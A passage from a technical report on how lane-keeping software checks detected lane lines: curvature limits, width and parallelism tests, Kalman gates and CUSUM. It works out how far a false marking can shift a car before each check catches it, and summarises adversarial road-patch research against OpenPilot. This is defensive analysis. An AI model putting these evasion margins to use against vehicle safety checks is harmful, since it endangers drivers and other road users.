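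For the clothoid alone, substituting c₁ = C/v³ and x = vt into c₁x³/6 gives an error of Ct³/6, which does not depend on speed. To keep the error below 0.735 m for 2.5 s, C would have to be under 0.28 m/s³. This is just below the bottom of the US range, so the check would reject every transition built to the formula's minimum length. A plain arc would need a radius of at least about 3,280 m to meet the same error limit. Holzwarth counted 212 bends on 174 km of motorway-like road around Stuttgart, and 71 of them had radii below 1,000 m. A limit of 3,280 m would reject all 71 and probably many of the others.

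Assuming that the car follows the path perfectly can make the estimated time to reach a given error too short or too long. Real steering needs time to build up sideways acceleration. At ISO's recommended maximum rate of 5 m/s³, the plain arc takes about 1.1 s to produce the 0.735 m error instead of 0.9 s. The clothoid with A = R/3 requires only about 1 m/s³, so the steering can follow it with little delay. However, a controller that uses the path 30 m ahead may start turning before the false bend begins, so the error occurs earlier. If only one of the two lines bends, averaging them halves the error, but the car is still off by 0.735 m after about 2.1 s.

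Curvature limits are still useful. Where the limit on c₁ applies, the driver and any frame-to-frame comparison have 33 lane estimates to work with before the car reaches the mark, compared with about 20 under ISO's limits alone. The limit also removes the sharp swerves, which are the hardest for a driver to correct. But limits on c₀ and c₁ only test whether a road could exist, so a false bend on a straight road still passes if design rules allow that bend at the car's speed.

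Replacing an excessive curvature with the largest permitted one does not help either. The bend is still false but now looks plausible, so the car follows it at the maximum permitted curvature.

### Why a working limit has to be looser

If the limits were set exactly at the design values, the check would reject some real bends, and each false alarm would turn off or weaken lane keeping in a curve. The main difficulty is that the car can measure its own speed but not the road's design speed.

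*Geometric Design* (2012), a chapter of the US Federal Lands Highway manual, notes that many vehicles exceed the design speed on long straights and gentle curves and have to slow down for the sharpest bends. Drivers can also exceed the design speed without breaking the speed limit. Holzwarth lists bends with a radius of 600 m at Ebersbach, east of Stuttgart, on a section of road with a 120 km/h limit, where the table above calls for 750 m. The design speed for that type of road was usually 100 km/h.

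The limit is too loose when a car travels below the road's design speed. In a motorway jam at 40 km/h, the check accepts a radius of 55 m, although no designer would put such a bend on a motorway's main carriageway. The software can't tighten the limit without a map or some other indication of the road type, because 55 m is normal on a road designed for 40 km/h. A false bend in slow traffic can therefore be eight times as sharp as the one in the running example, and it reaches the 0.735 m mark about as quickly.

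Some bends are sharper than the rules allow. RAL permits radii 15% below its recommended range in justified cases, which makes 340 m possible at 100 km/h. *Geometric Design* reports that rebuilt US roads occasionally keep old curves that are too tight for the posted speed. Holzwarth's survey suggests that such bends are uncommon on better roads, since only two of 212 bends were below the current 470 m. It also found that bends under 650 m had about twice the accident cost per vehicle-kilometre of the rest of the network, and the draft of the next German guideline adopts 650 m as the minimum. New roads will have gentler bends, but the check can't become stricter while the old roads are in use.

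Ramps are harder still. Suppose a driver leaves a motorway for a ramp bend of 130 m radius, suited to 60 km/h, and brakes gently at 2 m/s² to reach that speed where the bend begins. With 40 m to go, the car is still doing 75 km/h. The bend is already in the camera's view, but a check using the present speed would require a radius of at least about 220 m and reject it. Some drivers brake even later. *Horizontal Alignment* mentions drivers who run off the first curve after a freeway exit because the ramp gave them too little distance to slow down. Banking varies as well. Main Roads Western Australia's *Horizontal Curve Tables* cap it at 6% in general but allow 10% on loop ramps. If the camera doesn't measure banking, the software has to assume the higher figure, which at 100 km/h lowers the minimum radius from 437 to 358 m.

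On Texas roads designed for 85 to 100 mph, engineers normally keep side forces below the permitted maximum, but TxDOT's *Horizontal Alignment* rules allow them to use that margin for temporary traffic control during construction.

The curvature limit needs a separate allowance for measurement error. The false points in the eight-point example shifted the quadratic's curvature by 0.0007 per metre. The same shift would make a real bend with a radius of 437 m look like one with a radius of 333 m.

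ISO's cap of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration is one natural choice for a looser limit, because the system couldn't follow a sharper bend anyway. At 100 km/h, this means a minimum radius of 257 m. That leaves room for the 340 m exception, the steeper banking and the measurement error, though not for all of them together, and it would still reject the ramp. With this limit, a false bend that begins as a clothoid with A = R/3 takes the car to the 0.735 m mark in about 1.15 s, so the looser limit loses most of the time that the stricter one gained.

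## Checks on lane width and on whether the two lines run parallel

Curvature limits test each line on its own, and comparing the two lines adds a further check. Road builders keep a lane at nearly the same width over long stretches, and a false marking may disturb only one side. Suppose the left line on the example car's straight road appears to bend away with a radius of 437 m. That bend passes the curvature limit at 100 km/h, but it makes the lane 5.4 m wide 40 m ahead.

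### Measuring the width along the road

If positions to the left are positive, the lane width at distance x is

w(x) = y_L(x) − y_R(x)

where y_L and y_R are the curves fitted to the left and right lines. For a car in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, y_L is 1.8 m and y_R is −1.8 m beside the car. Subtracting one cubic from the other gives a third cubic:

w(x) = w₀ + Δθ·x + Δc₀·x²/2 + Δc₁·x³/6

Here w₀ is the width beside the car. The Δ terms are the left line's heading, curvature and rate of change of curvature minus the right line's. If the lines are parallel, all three differences are close to zero and the width stays at w₀.

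They are not exactly zero on a bend, because the inner line follows a slightly tighter arc than the outer one. Also, w(x) is measured at right angles to the car's heading, so it crosses a curved lane at a slant and overstates its width. For a 3.6 m lane on a bend with a 437 m radius, the error 40 m ahead is a negligible 1.5 cm. It reaches 13 cm where the road has turned by 15°.

*Lane Detection using Graph Search and Geometric Constraints for Formula Student Driverless* (2024), written for a student competition between driverless racing cars, checks lane width by pairing points on the two boundaries and measuring the straight-line distance within each pair. Pairs near the far end can overestimate the width until more of the boundary comes into view, so the algorithm abandons a candidate lane only if later points cannot change the pair with the bad width.

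### Three tests of width

The simplest test checks that the width stays within absolute limits, such as 2.7 to 4.5 m, everywhere the camera can see the lane.

A tighter test compares the current lane width with a reference width, which the software averages over recent driving or reads from a map. The test might allow a difference of up to 0.3 m.

A parallelism check compares the lane's width far ahead with its width beside the car, and fails if the two differ by more than a threshold. It needs no assumption about how wide the lane should be, but it can't detect a line that has shifted sideways without turning.

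Whether a width check catches an error depends heavily on how far ahead the software measures the width. Suppose one line has the false 1,400 m bend from the eight-point example and the other line is correct. The lane then looks too wide by 5 mm beside the car, 0.17 m at 30 m ahead and 0.36 m at 40 m. A check against a remembered width with a tolerance of 0.3 m therefore catches the error only if the software measures about 40 m ahead, where the detected points are usually least accurate.

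### How far a false line can still move the car

Suppose the left line is wrong by e_L and the right line by e_R, with errors to the left positive. Then:

error in lane width = e_L − e_R

error in lane centre = (e_L + e_R)/2

A width test measures the difference between the position errors of the two lines, but the car follows the lane centre, whose error is their average. If both lines are estimated 0.4 m too far out, the lane looks 0.8 m too wide although its centre is correct. Shifting both lines 0.4 m to the left puts the centre 0.4 m off without changing the width. The size of the centre error can be worked out from the width error only if one of the lines is correct, in which case it is half the width error.

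With absolute limits of 2.7 and 4.5 m on lane width, one detected line of a 3.6 m lane can be 0.9 m too far out and still pass the check. The estimated lane centre is then off by 0.45 m if the software averages the two lines, or by the full 0.9 m if it uses only the false line and assumes a lane width of 3.6 m. The table compares this with the other tests.

| Test | Largest movement that passes | Centre error, lines averaged | Centre error, false line alone |
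|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of 2.7 and 4.5 m, one line false | 0.9 m | 0.45 m | 0.9 m |
| Remembered width of 3.6 m, tolerance 0.3 m, one line false | 0.3 m | 0.15 m | 0.3 m |
| Near and far width only, one line shifted without turning | no limit | half the movement | the full movement |
| All three tests, both lines moving together | no limit | the full movement | the full movement |

If one line is false, the absolute limits keep the car inside the 0.735 m mark as long as the software averages, but they fail under single-sided centring. A lane-keeping system that builds up sideways acceleration at ISO's recommended maximum rate can move the car 0.9 m sideways in about 1.8 s, so the example car would have time to pass the mark.

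Absolute width limits also have to allow for the widest lanes, so they are least effective in narrow ones. In a 2.7 m lane, one detected line could be displaced outward by 1.8 m before the measured width reached 4.5 m. Averaging the two lines would then put the estimated centre 0.9 m off, but the RAV4 has only 0.285 m to spare on each side.

A remembered width is stricter, but the memory itself can drift. Suppose the software keeps a running average that closes 1/τ of its gap to the current width each second, where τ is a time in seconds. A false line that keeps the measured width 0.3 m above the memory always passes, and the memory follows it at 0.3/τ metres a second. After t seconds, the line has moved

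0.3 × (1 + t/τ) metres

With τ = 1 s, that comes to 1.05 m in 2.5 s. The line would reach the absolute limit of 0.9 m first, so the memory adds almost no protection against a gradual error. With τ = 10 s, the line can move 0.375 m, and averaging reduces this to a centre error of 0.19 m. But a long memory also makes the test slower to accept real changes. If the road narrowed abruptly from 3.6 to 3.2 m, the test with τ = 10 s would fail for about 3 s.

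These checks cannot detect an error that moves both lines together. When both lines follow a false bend of 437 m radius, the width at 40 m changes by only 1.5 cm, just as it would in a real bend. Every false bend in the previous section's tables therefore passes all three width tests if it affects both lines.

### Rejecting a lane or giving it less weight

The student racing algorithm rejects a candidate lane outright if its width is out of range at any point. This suits a search through many possible boundaries, where there is usually another candidate to try. A lane-keeping system may have only one pair of lines, and if it discards them it has nothing to steer by.

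Hard rejection can also make the steering unsteady. If a false line is about 0.9 m out and the measurement noise is a few centimetres, the lane may pass in one frame and fail in the next. Each switch could make the desired path jump by up to 0.45 m.

A system can also reduce the lines' weight gradually as the width becomes less plausible, and give the remaining weight to another estimate of the path. Suppose the lines keep full weight up to a width error of 0.3 m, then lose it linearly until it reaches zero at 0.9 m. If one line is false and the other estimate is correct, the centre error peaks at 0.17 m, when the width error is 0.45 m, and shrinks as the width error grows further. Hard rejection at 0.9 m would allow a centre error of up to 0.45 m. The benefit depends entirely on the other estimate being correct.

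OpenPilot formerly combined its estimates with gradual weights, though it later stopped steering by lane lines. Fontana (2021), in *Self-Driving Cars and Openpilot*, quotes the relevant code from version 0.8.7, released in July 2021. Each line had a probability, p_L or p_R, and gave its own estimate of the path. The software combined them in three steps:

1. It averaged the two estimates, weighting each by its line's probability.
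2. It calculated a total weight for the lines, p = p_L + p_R − p_L·p_R.
3. It gave the averaged estimate the weight p, and gave the remaining 1 − p to the path that the neural network predicted directly.

The remainder, (1 − p_L)(1 − p_R), is the probability that both detections are wrong if errors in the two lines are independent. They may well not be, since glare or a dirty road can affect both lines at once.

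The formula makes the lines dominate unless both probabilities are low. With both at 0.9, the lines get 99% of the weight, and a left line that is 0.9 m out moves the path by 0.45 m. With both at 0.5, they still get 75%, and the path moves by 0.34 m. If the right line's probability falls to zero while the left stays at 0.9, the left line alone gets 90% and the path moves by 0.81 m. (These figures assume that the network's own path is correct and that each line's estimate lies half of a fixed lane width from it.)

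*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) connected four other lane detectors to OpenPilot's steering controller and used the plain average of the two lane lines as the desired path, so half of any error in one line would reach the controller.

### Steering by one line when the other is hidden

If the camera detects only one line, w(x) is undefined and none of the three tests can run. The curvature limit and any check on how the line moves from frame to frame still apply. Hiding one line also removes the benefit of averaging, so a false marking on the other side is about twice as effective, even if both lines would have passed the tests.

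Single-sided centring can be wrong even when the detected marking is real, because it depends on the assumed lane width. Suppose the lane is 3.2 m wide and the software assumes 3.6 m. Steering by the left line puts the car 0.2 m right of centre, and steering by the right line puts it 0.2 m left of centre. If the software switches between the lines, the path jumps by 0.4 m.

*Evaluation of Local Planner-Based Stanley Control in Autonomous RC Car Racing Series* (2024) describes this problem in small racing cars that detect track walls by laser. The software picks the more representative side and shifts it by half the track width to get the centre line. If the assumed width is constant, the centre line fluctuates and the steering oscillates when the chosen side changes between steps. Estimating the width point by point with a moving average solved this, and the estimate kept up even when the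 track widened rapidly from 1 to 2 m.

A system can also reconstruct a hidden line. Huang and Teller represent a lane as a centre line with a half-width that varies along it, so observations of one boundary also update the estimate of the other when it is faded or behind traffic. *Lane detection using lane boundary marker network with road geometry* predicts missing boundaries by assuming that lane lines are parallel and equally spaced. The method gives the detected line more weight than the predicted one where the image gives strong evidence for a boundary. Compared with the best earlier methods, the complete method improved the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false lines, by 7.8% on the CULane dataset and by 1.2% on TuSimple.

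Reconstructing a missing line from its neighbour is useful on worn roads, but it can make the width check ineffective. The copied line is parallel to its neighbour and at the standard distance from it, so the pair will have a perfect width even if the neighbour is false. Software that reconstructs lines therefore has to record which lines it detected and run the width tests only on those.

### Using width to detect a lane split

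US patent 9,830,517, *Road branch detection and path selection for lane centering* (2017), uses the change in width to handle exits and forks. At an exit, the line on one side may follow the ramp while the line on the other side continues along the road. A car that steered by the average of the two would drift towards the gap between them. If an accurate position and an up-to-date map are available, the system can use them to find the split. Otherwise it works as follows:

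1. It fits a clothoid to each line.
2. It calculates the lane width beside the car and at a chosen distance ahead, anywhere from 0.5 to 100 m.
3. It subtracts the near width from the far width. If the increase exceeds a threshold, it reports a split. The patent suggests a threshold of at least 20% of the lane width or at least 50 cm.
4. It decides on which side the split is, and ignores that line.
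5. It steers half an average lane width from the other line. The average can come from earlier measurements or from a map.

A separate test for merging lanes compares each line's sideways position with a curve stored a little earlier. It reports a merge if the position has jumped by more than a similar threshold and there is no split. The system can wait for several consecutive detections before it switches to single-sided centring, so that it doesn't react to a single bad image. It can return to normal after a set distance.

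The patent is about real road layouts, but the same test would respond to a false line that leads away from the lane. If the example car compares the width beside it with the width 50 m ahead, using a threshold of 0.5 m, a straight false line can diverge by up to 0.01 radians (0.57°) without triggering the test. If the other line is correct, averaging the two lines gives a centre error of 0.35 m after 2.5 s. With the 20% threshold, which is 0.72 m in a 3.6 m lane, the error is 0.50 m. In both cases the car stays inside the mark.

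Above the threshold, the result depends on choosing the correct side. The patent gives two ways to do this:

- If one line is solid and the other is dashed, the split is on the solid side. This works for an ordinary exit, where the edge line of the road leads into the ramp. It gives no answer in the middle lane of a motorway, where both lines are usually dashed.
- If the car is in the leftmost lane, the split is on the left, and if it is in the rightmost lane, the split is on the right. In any other lane, the system assumes that the split is on the right.

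That default is risky if a false line diverges to the left of a car in a middle lane. The system correctly detects the widening, but it then ignores the true right line and steers by the false left one. If the divergence is just above the 20% threshold, the centre error after 2.5 s doubles from 0.50 to 1.0 m. The car passes the 0.735 m mark after about 1.8 s, assuming the system switches to single-sided centring immediately.

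The test also detects only widening. A false line that leans inward makes the lane appear to narrow ahead, which does not count as a split, so an absolute minimum width would have to catch it.

### The Dirty Road Patch experiments

Sato and colleagues ran the best-known experiments with false markings on roads that have visible lane lines. They tested OpenPilot, mainly version 0.7.0 from December 2019, with patches that looked like dirty road repairs. They used 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried in each clip to push the car left and, in a separate run, right, for a total of 80 scenarios. The researchers inserted the patches digitally into the recorded images and used a model of the car's motion to calculate where it would go and what the camera would record next.

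The car left its lane within 2.5 s in 97.5% of the scenarios with the least conspicuous patches and in all of them with the more conspicuous ones. The average time to leave the lane was between 0.886 and 0.903 s. The attack had similar success rates, 90% and 100%, against two earlier versions of the lane-detection network. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier on a highway or an oncoming truck on a local road in every run.

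Painting an ordinary white line on the road worked much less well than using a patch. Even at the best of many positions tried for each scenario, the line's success rate ranged from 2.5% for the shortest marking to 54% for the longest, while patches covering the same areas succeeded in 66% to 100% of cases. The true lines were still in view, so a plain extra line had to compete with them, whereas the patch changed where the network placed the lines it had already found.

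In 2021, Sato, Shen and colleagues added a test with a Toyota Camry, reported in *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*. While the car drove at about 28 mph (45 km/h), they replaced the output of OpenPilot's lane detector with false lane data from the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten of these runs and in none of ten normal runs.

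Once the lane estimate was wrong in the test, the lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same false lines. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 s before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. Because the test bypassed the camera, it gives no evidence about how often a real patch would deceive the detector.

Whether a width test could have detected the patches depends on how the left and right lines moved. The clearest evidence comes from a 1:12 scale test in which Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch on paper and filmed them with OpenPilot's camera. Both detected lines matched the printed ones without the patch, but with it they bent strongly to the left, as did the desired path, and the steering command changed from 0.9° right to 24.5° left.

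The paper does not report the lane width during the attacks, so it is unclear how nearly parallel the lines remained. They would not have needed to be very parallel to pass the width check, since the left line could move 0.885 m and the right line 0.585 m, shifting the centre 0.735 m to the left while keeping the width within 0.3 m of the remembered value. If only the left line had moved, it would have needed to move 1.47 m, making the lane 5.07 m wide and failing even the absolute limits. The parallelism check is the most likely of the three to have flagged the attacks, because the lines bent with distance and any difference between the bends would grow farther ahead. If both lines bent by the same amount, they would have passed this check too.

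A curvature limit might have done better. With the steering ratio and wheelbase from the earlier single-frame calculation, 24.5° at the steering wheel corresponds to a turn with a radius of roughly 95 m, far too sharp for a highway. This is only a rough guide to the lines' curvature, because the controller can command a sharper turn than the lines make.

Sato and colleagues tried five ways of cleaning up the camera image, such as compressing or blurring it, but did not test geometric checks. With the cleanup at settings that left normal driving unaffected, the patches still succeeded in at least 99% of cases.

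Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, examined how the patches affected OpenPilot's gradual weights. As the car approached a patch, the network's confidence in both lines fell sharply, and the software shifted weight to the directly predicted path, as designed. But that path also bent because it was not an independent estimate. It came from the same network and the same image.

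Their remedy treats low confidence as a warning. When confidence drops below a threshold, the software takes these steps:

1. It retrieves the most confident lane estimate from the last seven frames, or 0.35 s.
2. It moves each line inward by its estimated uncertainty. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a roughly triangular safe area.
3. It plans a path from these cautious lines, giving more weight to the less uncertain one, and blends this with the original path.
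4. It brakes.

In simulations at 20 m/s, patches pushed the original OpenPilot 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways and the modified version 0.1 to 0.4 m. Braking may account for some of that improvement. On recorded highway images, where the speed could not change, the modified software reduced a deviation of more than 1.5 m by about 67%, to roughly half a metre. The patches came from the original attack method, and the paper does not report testing patches designed to keep the network's confidence high.

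## Kalman tracking and the rejection of sudden jumps

Jiao and colleagues' software uses the last seven frames when the network's confidence drops, whereas a Kalman filter uses past detections in every frame. The filter predicts where the lane should appear next, compares this prediction with the new detection, and blends the two according to how uncertain each is. Dickmanns's vans relied on this frame-to-frame updating.

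The difference between a new measurement and the filter's prediction, called the innovation, also works as a plausibility check. A real lane line does not move half a metre sideways in a twentieth of a second, so a large innovation suggests a wrong detection.

### Predicting the lane from the car's movement

In *Lane departure detection for improved road geometry estimation*, Schön, Eidehall and Gustafsson use a state consisting of the lane's offset y₀ (measured to the lane centre), heading θ, curvature c₀, curvature rate c₁ and width W.

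Between two frames, the car travels a distance vΔt, where v is its speed and Δt is the time between frames. It also turns by ωΔt, where ω is the yaw rate, the speed at which the car rotates about its vertical axis. With positive values to the left, the prediction for the next frame is:

new y₀ = y₀ + vΔt·θ

new θ = θ + vΔt·c₀ − ωΔt

new c₀ = c₀ + vΔt·c₁

new c₁ = c₁

new W = W

The example car travels 1.39 m per frame. If the lane points 0.01 radians (0.57°) to the left of the car, the lane centre should be 1.4 cm farther left in the next frame. On a bend with a 437 m radius, the lane's direction changes by 0.18° per frame. A car that follows the bend turns by the same amount, so θ stays constant.

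The camera in this design measures the distances to the left and right lines, the heading and the curvature. The predicted positions of the two lines are y₀ + W/2 and y₀ − W/2. The camera does not measure c₁, so the filter has to infer it from how c₀ changes over time.

In *Stable Road Lane Model Based on Clothoids*, Gackstatter, Thomas and colleagues give every lane line its own Kalman filter and track up to eight lines at once, four on each side of the car. The software assigns a detected line to a track only if it is close to that track and a suitable distance from its inner neighbour, given the current lane width.

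A much simpler version leaves out the car's movement and assumes that the lane will look almost the same in the next frame. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018) describes a student-competition filter of this kind, applied to the three coefficients of a quadratic centre line. Its designers justified the assumption by the car's low speed and the high frame rate.

### Blending prediction and measurement

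Cantone and Chirkis (2019), in *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, a US Navy report on navigation systems, set out the standard equations. For a lane, they work as follows:

1. **Predict the state.** The five equations above give the predicted state x⁻.
2. **Predict the uncertainty.** P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q. The matrix P contains the variances of the five numbers and the links between their errors. F contains the coefficients of the prediction equations, and Q, the process variance, allows for changes that the equations leave out.
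3. **Calculate the innovation.** ν = z − Hx⁻. Here z is the new measurement, and H converts the state into the quantities that the camera measures.
4. **Calculate the innovation's expected variance.** S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R, where R is the variance of the camera's measurement errors.
5. **Calculate the gain.** K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹. The gain determines how much of the innovation goes into the new estimate.
6. **Update.** The new state is x⁻ + Kν, and its uncertainty falls to (I − KH)P⁻, where I is the identity matrix.

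If the prediction is uncertain and the camera is accurate, the gain is high and the estimate moves most of the way to the measurement. If the camera is noisy, the gain is low.

Designers choose both Q and R, but Q matters more here. Cantone and Chirkis warn that a filter with too small a Q gives too little weight to measurements and can drift from the true state, while one with too large a Q follows the measurements and their noise.

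The Kalman filter equations reduce the effect of a wrong measurement but never reject it. *Preprocessing Methods of Lane Detection and Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists this inability to reject outliers as a weakness of Kalman filters for lanes. The usual remedy is to add a gate.

### The gate

A gate is the largest innovation that the filter accepts. For a single measurement, the software divides the squared innovation by its expected variance and accepts the measurement if

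ν²/S ≤ γ

If the errors are Gaussian, ν²/S follows a chi-square distribution, which gives the threshold γ for any chosen rate of false rejections. A threshold of 6.635 rejects 1% of correct measurements and corresponds to a gate of ±2.58 standard deviations. At 20 frames a second, that is one false rejection every five seconds on average, which does little harm if the next measurement passes.

With several measurements, the test value is νᵀS⁻¹ν and the threshold rises with the number of measurements. At the 1% level, it is 9.21 for two measurements and 13.28 for four. A joint test therefore accepts a larger error in a single measurement. If the errors are independent and the other three measurements match their predictions, the fourth can be off by 3.6 standard deviations and still pass. However, the joint test can detect a combination of moderate errors that would pass separately.

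When a measurement fails the test, the filter skips the update and keeps its prediction, as *Automated Driving Systems Data Acquisition and Processing Platform* (2022) describes for vehicle tracks. This works well against gross errors. In *FusionCore demo*, a forum post about robot positioning software, a developer injected false satellite positions 500 m from a simulated robot. The test value reached 60,505 against a threshold of 16, and the position estimate did not move.

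Lane errors are smaller, but *Robust Lane Tracking with Multi-mode Observation Model and Particle Filtering* (2017) points out that the noise in lane tracking is not Gaussian. A nominal 1% gate may therefore reject more or fewer correct lines than intended.

Cantone and Chirkis suggest a gate of five or more standard deviations to remove instrument failures while keeping unusual but correct measurements. They also warn that any gate can reject correct measurements during hard manoeuvres.

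### A line that jumps by 0.25 m or 0.5 m

A one-dimensional filter illustrates what the gate does. It tracks the lateral offset of one line and predicts that the offset will stay the same. Suppose the process variance Q is 0.0004 m² per frame (a standard deviation of 2 cm) and the measurement variance R is 0.01 m² (a standard deviation of 10 cm).

After many frames, the uncertainty removed by each update equals the uncertainty added by each prediction. The predicted variance then satisfies

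P² − QP − QR = 0

which gives P = 0.0022 m². The innovation variance is S = P + R = 0.0122 m², and the gain is K = P/S = 0.18. The 99% gate is √(6.635 × 0.0122) = 0.28 m.

Suppose the detected line suddenly moves 0.25 m to the side and stays there. The innovation is inside the gate, so the filter accepts it at once. Each update closes 18% of the remaining gap, and after n frames the estimate has moved by

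0.25 × (1 − 0.82ⁿ) metres

After 10 frames, or half a second, the estimate has covered 86% of the distance, so the filter smooths the jump but does not prevent it.

If the line moves 0.5 m instead, the innovation is outside the gate and the estimate stays where it is. Without a gate, the estimate would move 9 cm in the first frame and 43 cm after 10 frames. As long as the camera still detects the true line, the filter can keep using it and rejecting the false one.

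### Coasting and the growing gate

If the camera detects no acceptable line, the filter coasts, meaning it continues by prediction alone. The uncertainty grows with every frame because step 2 keeps adding Q and no update reduces it, so the gate grows too. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes the same effect in tracking other cars, where the region in which a track accepts a measurement grows with the time since its last correction.

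In the one-dimensional example, the 0.5 m jump passes when

6.635 × (0.0122 + 0.0004n) ≥ 0.25

where n is the number of frames since the first rejection. This happens at n = 64, so the filter rejects the line 64 times and accepts it on the 65th frame. By then, 3.2 s have passed and the car has travelled about 90 m.

The gain has also grown from 0.18 to 0.74, so the first accepted measurement moves the estimate by 0.37 m in a single frame. This is much more abrupt than if the filter had accepted the line at the start.

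The delay exceeds the 2.5 s limit, so this case still counts as a failure. A tracker that also estimates the heading may accept the line much sooner, because a small heading error makes the offset error grow as the car moves. If the heading has a standard deviation of 0.3° when coasting begins, the gate reaches 0.5 m after about 0.9 s.

How long a prediction remains useful depends mainly on the yaw rate and the expected curvature. Gackstatter and colleagues tested this by having their software ignore all detected lines for several seconds and predict the lane from a yaw-rate sensor and a map. At about 50 km/h, the predicted lines were less than 1 m from their true positions after 10 s. At about 130 km/h, the software correctly followed a lane change to the right, but then misclassified a slight steering correction as a change back to the left. With a less accurate map, it reported several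 lane changes although the car had stayed in its lane.

The difference between the speeds is what we would expect from the geometry, because a constant yaw-rate error ε produces a sideways error of about ½vεt². Over 10 s, a yaw-rate error of 0.08° per second adds up to 1 m at 50 km/h and 2.6 m at 130 km/h. It would cause an error of about 0.2 m during the example car's 3.2 s of coasting.

Some software limits coasting instead of letting the gate grow. *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)* (2018) describes a lane filter that repeats its last output for up to 10 frames without a measurement (half a second at 20 frames a second) and then reports no lane.

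Coasting can also make a filter reject the true line. Suppose the example filter loses the line for two seconds while its prediction drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s. When the line reappears, it is 0.6 m from the prediction, but the gate has grown to only 0.43 m. If the drift continues, the gap grows faster than the gate.

*Analysis on FusionCore vs robot_localization*, another forum post about the robot software, describes this happening with poor satellite signals. The filter rejected a few positions, drifted, and then rejected the correct positions it needed to recover. The other program accepted every position, so it followed the noise but recovered as soon as the signal improved. To address the problem, the developers made the filter increase Q after several consecutive rejections, which makes the gate grow faster.

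In lane keeping, this solution helps the filter recover the true line but also makes it accept a persistent false line sooner, because rejections alone don't show whether the prediction or the detected line is wrong. Rules for ending and restarting a track have the same drawback.

### How far accepted measurements can move the estimate

The gate also sets a limit on gradual errors. An accepted innovation is at most √(γS), and the filter adds K times the innovation to its prediction. One frame can therefore move the estimate by at most

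K√(γS)

or the gain times the gate. In the example, this is 0.18 × 0.28 m, or about 5 cm. At 20 frames a second, it comes to 1 m/s.

For this one-dimensional filter, the limit has an even simpler form. In the steady state, each update removes a variance of KP and each prediction adds Q, so KP = Q. Since P = KS, this means K²S = Q, and the limit becomes

√(γQ)

The camera's noise cancels out because a noisier camera widens the gate but lowers the gain. The result depends only on the threshold and on how far the designer allows a real line to move between frames.

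The filter guarantees nothing tighter than this limit, which is too loose to protect the example car. At 1 m/s, the estimate could be off by 0.735 m after 15 frames (0.75 s) and by 2.6 m after 2.5 s. With a gate of five standard deviations, the limit doubles to 2 m/s. These are worst cases for the estimate, and the car itself would take longer to move that far.

The limit also applies only while the filter is receiving acceptable measurements. After 3.2 s of coasting, a single frame can move the estimate by 37 cm instead of 5 cm.

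Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, derive a similar bound for any linear system with a Kalman filter. They assume the worst case, in which false measurements stay exactly within the test's limit and noise never pushes one over it. They find that the total error is bounded only if the system's own dynamics make errors decay, as in the chemical reactor they simulate. Errors in a lane offset don't decay on their own. If the lane estimate is 0.5 m too far left, the prediction doesn't correct it, so the error can keep growing as long as the measurements pass the test.

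A tighter limit requires a smaller Q. To keep the estimate within 0.735 m over 50 frames, the process standard deviation would have to fall from 2 cm to 5.7 mm per frame. The filter could then follow real sideways movement only up to 0.29 m/s. A driver who changes lanes in four seconds moves sideways at about 0.9 m/s on average, so the filter would start rejecting the true line during an ordinary lane change unless its prediction allowed for the car's movement.

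*Vision-Based Robust Lane Detection and Tracking in Challenging Conditions* (Sultana, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler rule, which is to look for each line within a fixed range around its position in the previous frame. The range is just under 6% of the image width on either side, based on how far lines moved in more than 300 frames. The method takes 0.99 ms per frame, compared with the 2.36 ms the paper cites for a Kalman filter.

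The method saves time, but its limit is much weaker. The new position replaces the old one, equivalent to a gain of 1. If a 3.6 m lane fills half the image width at the height where the software measures it, 6% of the width is 0.43 m, so two frames could move the estimate past the 0.735 m mark. The fixed range removes distant false lines but offers almost no protection against a line that moves steadily.

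### Adding up small innovations with CUSUM

A gate tests each innovation separately, so it cannot distinguish ten small innovations that alternate between left and right from ten that all point left. The first pattern is ordinary noise, while the second suggests that the detected line is moving away from the prediction.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a test for the second pattern. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for monitoring industrial processes. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) derives it from sequential testing, in which each new observation leads to a decision to accept, reject or continue collecting data. The main use of CUSUM is to detect gradual shifts.

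For a lane line, the software first divides each innovation by its standard deviation, u = ν/√S. It then keeps a running sum for movement to the left:

C = max(0, previous C + u − k)

The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero when the innovations are only noise. If C exceeds a threshold h, the software raises an alarm. A second sum, with the sign of u reversed, detects movement to the right.

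Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the test should detect. The common default is 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation. The threshold h determines the false alarm rate. A value of 5 is common in industry, but at 20 frames a second it would cause a false alarm about every 23 s. Raising h to 10 extends this to about an hour if the innovations are Gaussian and independent. Real lane errors tend to persist over several frames, so a working threshold might need to be higher.

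The table shows how the one-dimensional filter responds to four false movements, with k = 0.5 and h = 10. It leaves out measurement noise.

| Movement of the detected line | Gate alone | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 0.25 m | Accepts it at once | No alarm; the sum peaks at 6 |
| Jump of 0.5 m | Rejects it for 3.2 s | Alarm on the third frame, if the sum includes rejected measurements |
| Steady 0.29 m/s (0.735 m in 2.5 s) | Accepts every frame | Alarm after 2.65 s |
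| Steady 1 m/s | Accepts every frame | Alarm after 0.5 s, when the estimate has moved 0.31 m |

CUSUM misses the 0.25 m jump because the filter adapts to it. As the estimate approaches the false line, the innovations shrink and the sum stops growing. Setting h = 5 would trigger the alarm on the fifth frame but cause far more false alarms.

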